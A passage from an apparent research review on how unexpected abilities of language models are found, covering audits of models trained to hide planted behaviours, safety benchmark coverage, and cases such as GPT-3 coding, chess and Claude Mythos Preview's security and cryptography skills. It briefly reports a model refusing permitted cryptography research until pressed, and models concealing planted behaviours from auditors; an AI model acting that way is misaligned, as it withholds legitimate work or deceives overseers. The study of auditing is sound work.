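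Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting something for the prober to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

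Success rates varied widely around the averages. Using conversation alone, the agent detected a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples.

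These figures are hard to apply to unknown abilities. The agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, which made its job easier. But the models had been trained to hide their behaviour, while a new ability from ordinary training is usually not hidden.

All 56 models had something planted, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measures false alarms on an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters. An AI auditor read 50 of the model's answers and had to describe the model's hidden quirk or say that there was none. The auditor correctly said there was none in only 8% of cases when the model had been asked directly, and in 49% and 53% under two other prompts. In the remaining cases, it usually claimed that the model was secretly trying to keep users engaged.

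False alarms about abilities should be easier to catch than false alarms about secret motives, for which there is no simple test. If a prober reports that a model can break a certain kind of code, a tester can give the model a new message in that code to decipher.

None of these studies planted an ability and counted how often an open-ended search found it. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging contest came closer because the hidden abilities were real, but the auditors had a set of tasks to look at. Researchers could run a direct test fairly simply by teaching a model an obscure skill, such as arithmetic in an invented notation, then running ACD on it and on a copy without that training, without telling the scientist model what to look for.

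### Who looks for the unexpected

Few published safety tests look for anything unexpected. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they examine:

| What the benchmark looks for | Number |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with tests fixed in advance | 170 |
| New examples of risks that researchers already expect | 33 |
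| Known problems in machine learning that safety tests usually ignore | 5 |
| Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Of the two benchmarks in the last row, one uses a language model to write the tests, and the other, LLMArena, tests how several models interact. The count probably makes open-ended testing look rarer than it is, because a search without a fixed list of tasks is not usually called a benchmark. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so a reader of the others could easily mistake a good score for a general assurance of safety.

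Developers' own plans show a similar gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety frameworks of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One criterion was whether a company commits to looking for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave without working from a fixed list of dangers. No company scored above 10%, a score that means the document barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none describes a process for finding them. The companies' overall scores were also low, from 8% to 34%, though even the lowest was close to the highest score on this criterion.

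The ratings cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a research paper in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers. Anthropic has also replaced its framework since the assessment. In practice, developers may have little choice but to do more open-ended testing. Kapoor and colleagues note that, by Anthropic's account, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most concrete tests.

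Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, their evaluations should include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, emergent properties and the limits of what a model can do. Neither companies nor regulators know what share of a model's abilities such testing would find, so it is harder to decide how much is enough.

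## Abilities discovered by accident or after release

A small literature describes cases in which a user, a researcher or the developer's own staff found that a language model could do something unexpected. Like a medical report on a single patient, each case can prove that something is possible but not show how common it is. The cases also show how people find abilities in practice and how long that takes, and they let researchers check whether any general signal had given a warning.

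### Web pages from GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and then let in testers a few at a time, according to AI Business' *Open AI's GPT-3 language model is blowing minds*. In July, Sharif Shameem, who ran a start-up called Debuild, posted on Twitter about a tool that used GPT-3. Business Insider reported that Shameem typed a plain description of a page with the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and the tool built the page.

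OpenAI seems to have learned from a tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research at the time, later told a conference that the company had noticed some unexpected abilities during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python, but found out about the JavaScript ability only when a user tweeted about it. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a press report of the talk. Amodei did not name the user there, but Shameem's tweet fits the description.

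OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write some code, so the surprise was only partial. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a later programming model, reports that GPT-3 wrote simple Python programs from short descriptions in early tests, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. The same paper introduced a benchmark of such problems, and GPT-3 solved 0% of them. A developer who relied on that benchmark in 2020 would have concluded that GPT-3 could not program, while users were getting code that worked after small corrections. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) describes one of these users, the designer Jordan Singer, who showed GPT-3 a few descriptions of phone apps with matching code for a design program. GPT-3 then wrote code for new descriptions, and that code usually needed only a tweak or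 two.

Amodei explained such discoveries by saying that a company may have to give a model to a million people before it learns some of what the model can do. For example, suppose one prompt in 100,000 would reveal an ability. If 50 testers try 200 prompts each, together they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million users try one prompt each, about ten of them should see it, though one of them still has to recognise it as unusual and report it.

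Held-out loss, the general signal available at the time, showed no sudden change that would have prompted a search for new abilities, and nothing in it suggested looking at web pages.

### Step-by-step reasoning

GPT-3 did better on hard problems when a prompt asked it to reason step by step. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, writes that researchers discovered this only several months after GPT-3 was in wide public use. The length of the delay depends on which paper counts as the discovery. The earliest one Bowman cites is from 2021, at least seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and the next two are from 2022, at least nineteen months after it.

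Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers at Google Brain gave one model the same mathematical word problem with and without a prompt to explain itself. The model solved the problem only with the prompt. The ability was already latent in the weights, which were the same both times, so comparing checkpoints could not have revealed it.

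BIG-Bench did not reveal it either, although its organisers had gathered tasks from many researchers to find the limits of what models could do. According to Quanta Magazine, prompts that asked for reasoning later brought out emergent abilities that the BIG-Bench study had not identified. The standard way of posing the tasks was unsuitable for finding these abilities, though the tasks themselves may have been adequate.

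Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the magazine that to study emergent abilities "you have to have a case in mind". The mathematical problem was such a case. The researchers could see the prompt's effect because they had chosen a problem with a known answer.

### Chess

In September 2023, many people who had tried to play chess against OpenAI's chatbots believed the models could not play the game. Grant Slatton, a hobbyist, had hoped to build a player rated about 1000 Elo from GPT-4. He described the board in words, wrote long prompts and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4 still lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead.

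OpenAI then released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a cheaper model that it had built to write English text. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote that week that the model had come out on Monday and that people online had quickly discovered how well it played chess. Slatton (2023) reported on Monday 18 September that the model played at about 1800 Elo, beat a version of the chess program Stockfish rated 1700, lost respectably to one rated 2000, and never attempted an illegal move.

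Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with d the player's rating minus the opponent's. Against a player rated 1000, one rated 1800 should score 99%. The gap between what Slatton had hoped for from GPT-4 and what the cheaper model could do was therefore about as large as the gap between a club player and a beginner.

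Slatton withdrew the earlier claim that GPT models cannot play chess, and suggested that it held only for models with the later training that turns them into chatbots. That was an early guess. dynomight (2024), in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, set 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest level and found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better than any of the others. dynomight listed four possible reasons:

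- Large models learn chess in pretraining, and training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained this one on more chess games.
- Some network designs suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete with each other.

Chatbots could play chess better than most users thought. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt, although most people knew it for making illegal moves. In November 2024, Willison (2024) reported on further experiments in which including three worked examples in the prompt greatly improved the model's play. Having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped.

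Chess may not have surprised OpenAI. Willison quotes a December 2023 paper in which the company mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included records of chess games, limited to players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had the same data, somebody chose those games on purpose and may well have expected the model to play. The public would then have discovered something that a few people inside the company already knew. The match between the cut-off and the model's rating suggests that it did have the same data, but the quotation is only about GPT-4.

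OpenAI did not publish the model's loss on chess records, which might have revealed its ability to play chess. A model that gives high probabilities to strong players' next moves can play reasonably well by choosing the most likely one. But someone would have had to think of measuring the loss on chess separately from the rest of the text.

### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

Matuschak's note also records Amodei's worry that a company might unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks. Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, built a model with that skill in 2026, but discovered the skill before releasing the model.

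*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a team at Anthropic, says that Mythos Preview could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 could almost never write working attacks. Given known flaws in a web browser, it had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

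According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, since someone who understands a program well enough to repair a flaw already knows much of what they need to exploit it. But the claim rules out only explicit training. Anthropic trains its models heavily on programming, a closely related skill, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see how much of it touched on security.

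The timing of this discovery is better documented than in the older cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports early signs during training that the model would have very strong general abilities. These signs worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done for an earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February, and Anthropic announced the model and its security skills on 7 April, so it found those skills after at most six weeks of use.

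Of all the cases, this case comes closest to a general signal that preceded the discovery of a particular ability. But Anthropic does not disclose what the early signs were, and they may have been ordinary benchmark scores. The model later scored well above the company's trend on AECI, a combined index, but that index could not have been the warning because Anthropic had not used it to track progress before this model. The company also tests every new model for security skills, so it would probably have found the ability without any warning. The early signs affected how carefully Anthropic handled the model, but there is no indication that anyone could tell from them which ability to look for.

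Progress in cybersecurity was also expected. The UK's AI Security Institute had tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. After running its own tests of Mythos Preview, it described the model as a step up in an area that was already improving rapidly. The size of the step surprised people. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw.

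Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model use to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. One company reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and made four false reports. Earlier models may therefore have had some of this ability without anyone spending enough money to use it.

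Epoch AI also notes that testers examined two versions of the model. An early internal checkpoint was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in security skills, but the version partners received in April was much stronger. A company that tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find mistakes in how programmers had implemented encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 28 July, reported that the model could also find flaws in the underlying mathematics, an ability Anthropic had not announced with the model. Mythos Preview had weakened a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody yet used and improved the best known attack on a deliberately simplified version of a standard cipher. Neither result endangered any working system.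 Anthropic told the signature scheme's designers in June, at most four months after staff began using the model.

A short test could easily have missed this. At first the model refused to work on the cipher, replying that nobody could improve on the existing research. The researcher wrote back that models tend to think such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Over the next few days, the researcher sent a few more messages, mostly telling the model not to settle for easy results or change the target. The main idea came after three days. Each of the two results cost roughly $100,000 in computing, so a benchmark with an ordinary budget and one fixed prompt would have recorded a failure.

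The model took about a week to find the attack on the cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. As with GPT-3 and programming, people built a benchmark for this kind of research after they had seen the ability. Anthropic worked with three universities to build it and released it with the results.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed. They do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods.

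This was a deliberate search, and it worked as intended, because the companies test for cryptographic skill to learn what a model can do before they release it. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate the delay. Two companies reaching similar results separately suggests that the ability comes with a general level of skill rather than from a peculiarity of one company's training. Anthropic's results in July may also have given both of them a reason to look harder.

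General measures of ability were improving at the time. OpenAI's loss had been falling unusually fast since February, and Anthropic's index was climbing. None of these readings pointed to cryptography, and without the dates, outsiders can't tell which of them came before the discoveries.

### A language the model had already seen

Some reports of unexpected abilities are false alarms. For example, in April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had not been trained to know Bengali but picked it up after a few prompts. In the same broadcast, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called such systems a "black box" that people in the field do not fully understand (Virtualization Review, 2023).

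The model was PaLM, and Google's paper on it listed Bengali among the languages in its training text, as the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, soon pointed out. Even a tiny share of such a dataset is a lot of text. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so a language that made up one token in 10,000 would account for 78 million of them.

The model could handle Bengali, but the claim about where the ability came from was wrong. This mistake is easy to make when nobody has set out to teach a skill. GPT-3's designers had not built it to write programs either, but text from the web contains plenty of code. Reading the list of training languages before the broadcast would have corrected the claim about Bengali. Carlini and colleagues had a stronger safeguard when they tested Mythos Preview on flaws that nobody had yet found, because the model could not have remembered the answers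 from any text.

Anthropic also had some smaller false alarms. In the first weeks of internal use, several staff reported that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up on each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had given it.

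### The cases side by side

| Ability and model | How people found it | Delay | General signal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing web pages (GPT-3) | A user's experiment | About two months after the paper on the model | Loss fell smoothly, with no break |
| Step-by-step reasoning (GPT-3) | Researchers tried new prompts | At least seven months after the paper | The same smooth loss |
| Chess (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) | Hobbyists' experiments | Less than a week after release | None published |
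| Exploiting security flaws (Claude Mythos Preview) | The developer's routine tests, then a wider search | At most six weeks after internal use began | Early signs of strong general ability |
| Mathematical flaws in ciphers (Claude Mythos Preview) | Staff pressed the model to keep trying | At most four months after internal use began | The same early signs |
| Weaknesses in internet cryptography (unreleased models) | Deliberate tests at two companies | Withheld | Loss and index rising, but order unknown |
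| False alarm: Bengali "untaught" (PaLM) | A broadcast | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The delays have different starting points, because the public rarely learns when a model finished training. For the three older cases, the true delay is longer than the table shows.

Outsiders made the older discoveries after release, while developers made the 2026 ones, mostly before anyone else had access. Developers may have become better at searching for new abilities. But the 2026 discoveries were also in computer security and cryptography, fields that developers already worried about and had specialists to test. Outsiders could still be the first to discover an ability in a field without such specialists, as they were with GPT-3's ability to write web pages.

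In the six real cases, nobody published a general signal that pointed to the particular ability in advance. But most of the detectors were never run. For example, nobody had run a crosscoder on GPT-3 or measured how quickly gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned chess from a few examples. The cases therefore shouldn't be counted as six misses. Even if all the detectors had been run, and the cases were a random sample, six failures would be compatible with success rates as high as 39%.

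### Abilities that leave no record

The recorded cases include only abilities that someone found, so they are not a random sample. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from them either, because the number of undiscovered abilities is unknown.

The bias can also make a signal look better than it is, but only if developers act on it by searching harder where it fires. Suppose a model gains 20 abilities and the signal flags 10 of them. The developer searches hard where the signal fires and finds 8 of the 10 flagged abilities, but searches less elsewhere and finds 2 of the other 10. Of the 10 abilities on record, 8 came with a warning, so the signal appears to have a sensitivity of 80% when the true figure is 50%.

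A similar problem can make the delay between release and discovery look too short for recent models, because abilities that take years to find are not yet in the table. If people find one ability a month after release and another after three years, the average delay is eighteen and a half months. A table compiled during the first year would include only the first ability and show a delay of one month. The short delays for the 2026 models are therefore weak evidence that discovery has sped up.

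False alarms are even less likely to be reported, because a developer who investigates an odd reading and finds nothing usually has no story to publish. The Bengali claim is an exception because it reached a television audience of millions, and the inflated research claims are another because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Anthropic adds that it mainly followed up positive claims, which biases its sample. Case reports also leave out the times when a signal correctly raised no alarm, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

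Harmless and showy abilities are probably overrepresented among the public cases. Anyone can check a web page or a game of chess in minutes and post it online, while specialists need weeks to verify an attack on a cipher. The most dangerous abilities may be missing because companies have good reasons to keep the details secret, as in December.

A developer could collect better evidence by recording every alarm before anyone investigates it, as Howe did for induction heads, and then searching just as thoroughly at checkpoints that raised no alarm. The resulting figures would include checkpoints without alarms and investigations that found nothing, but they would still cover only abilities the search could find.
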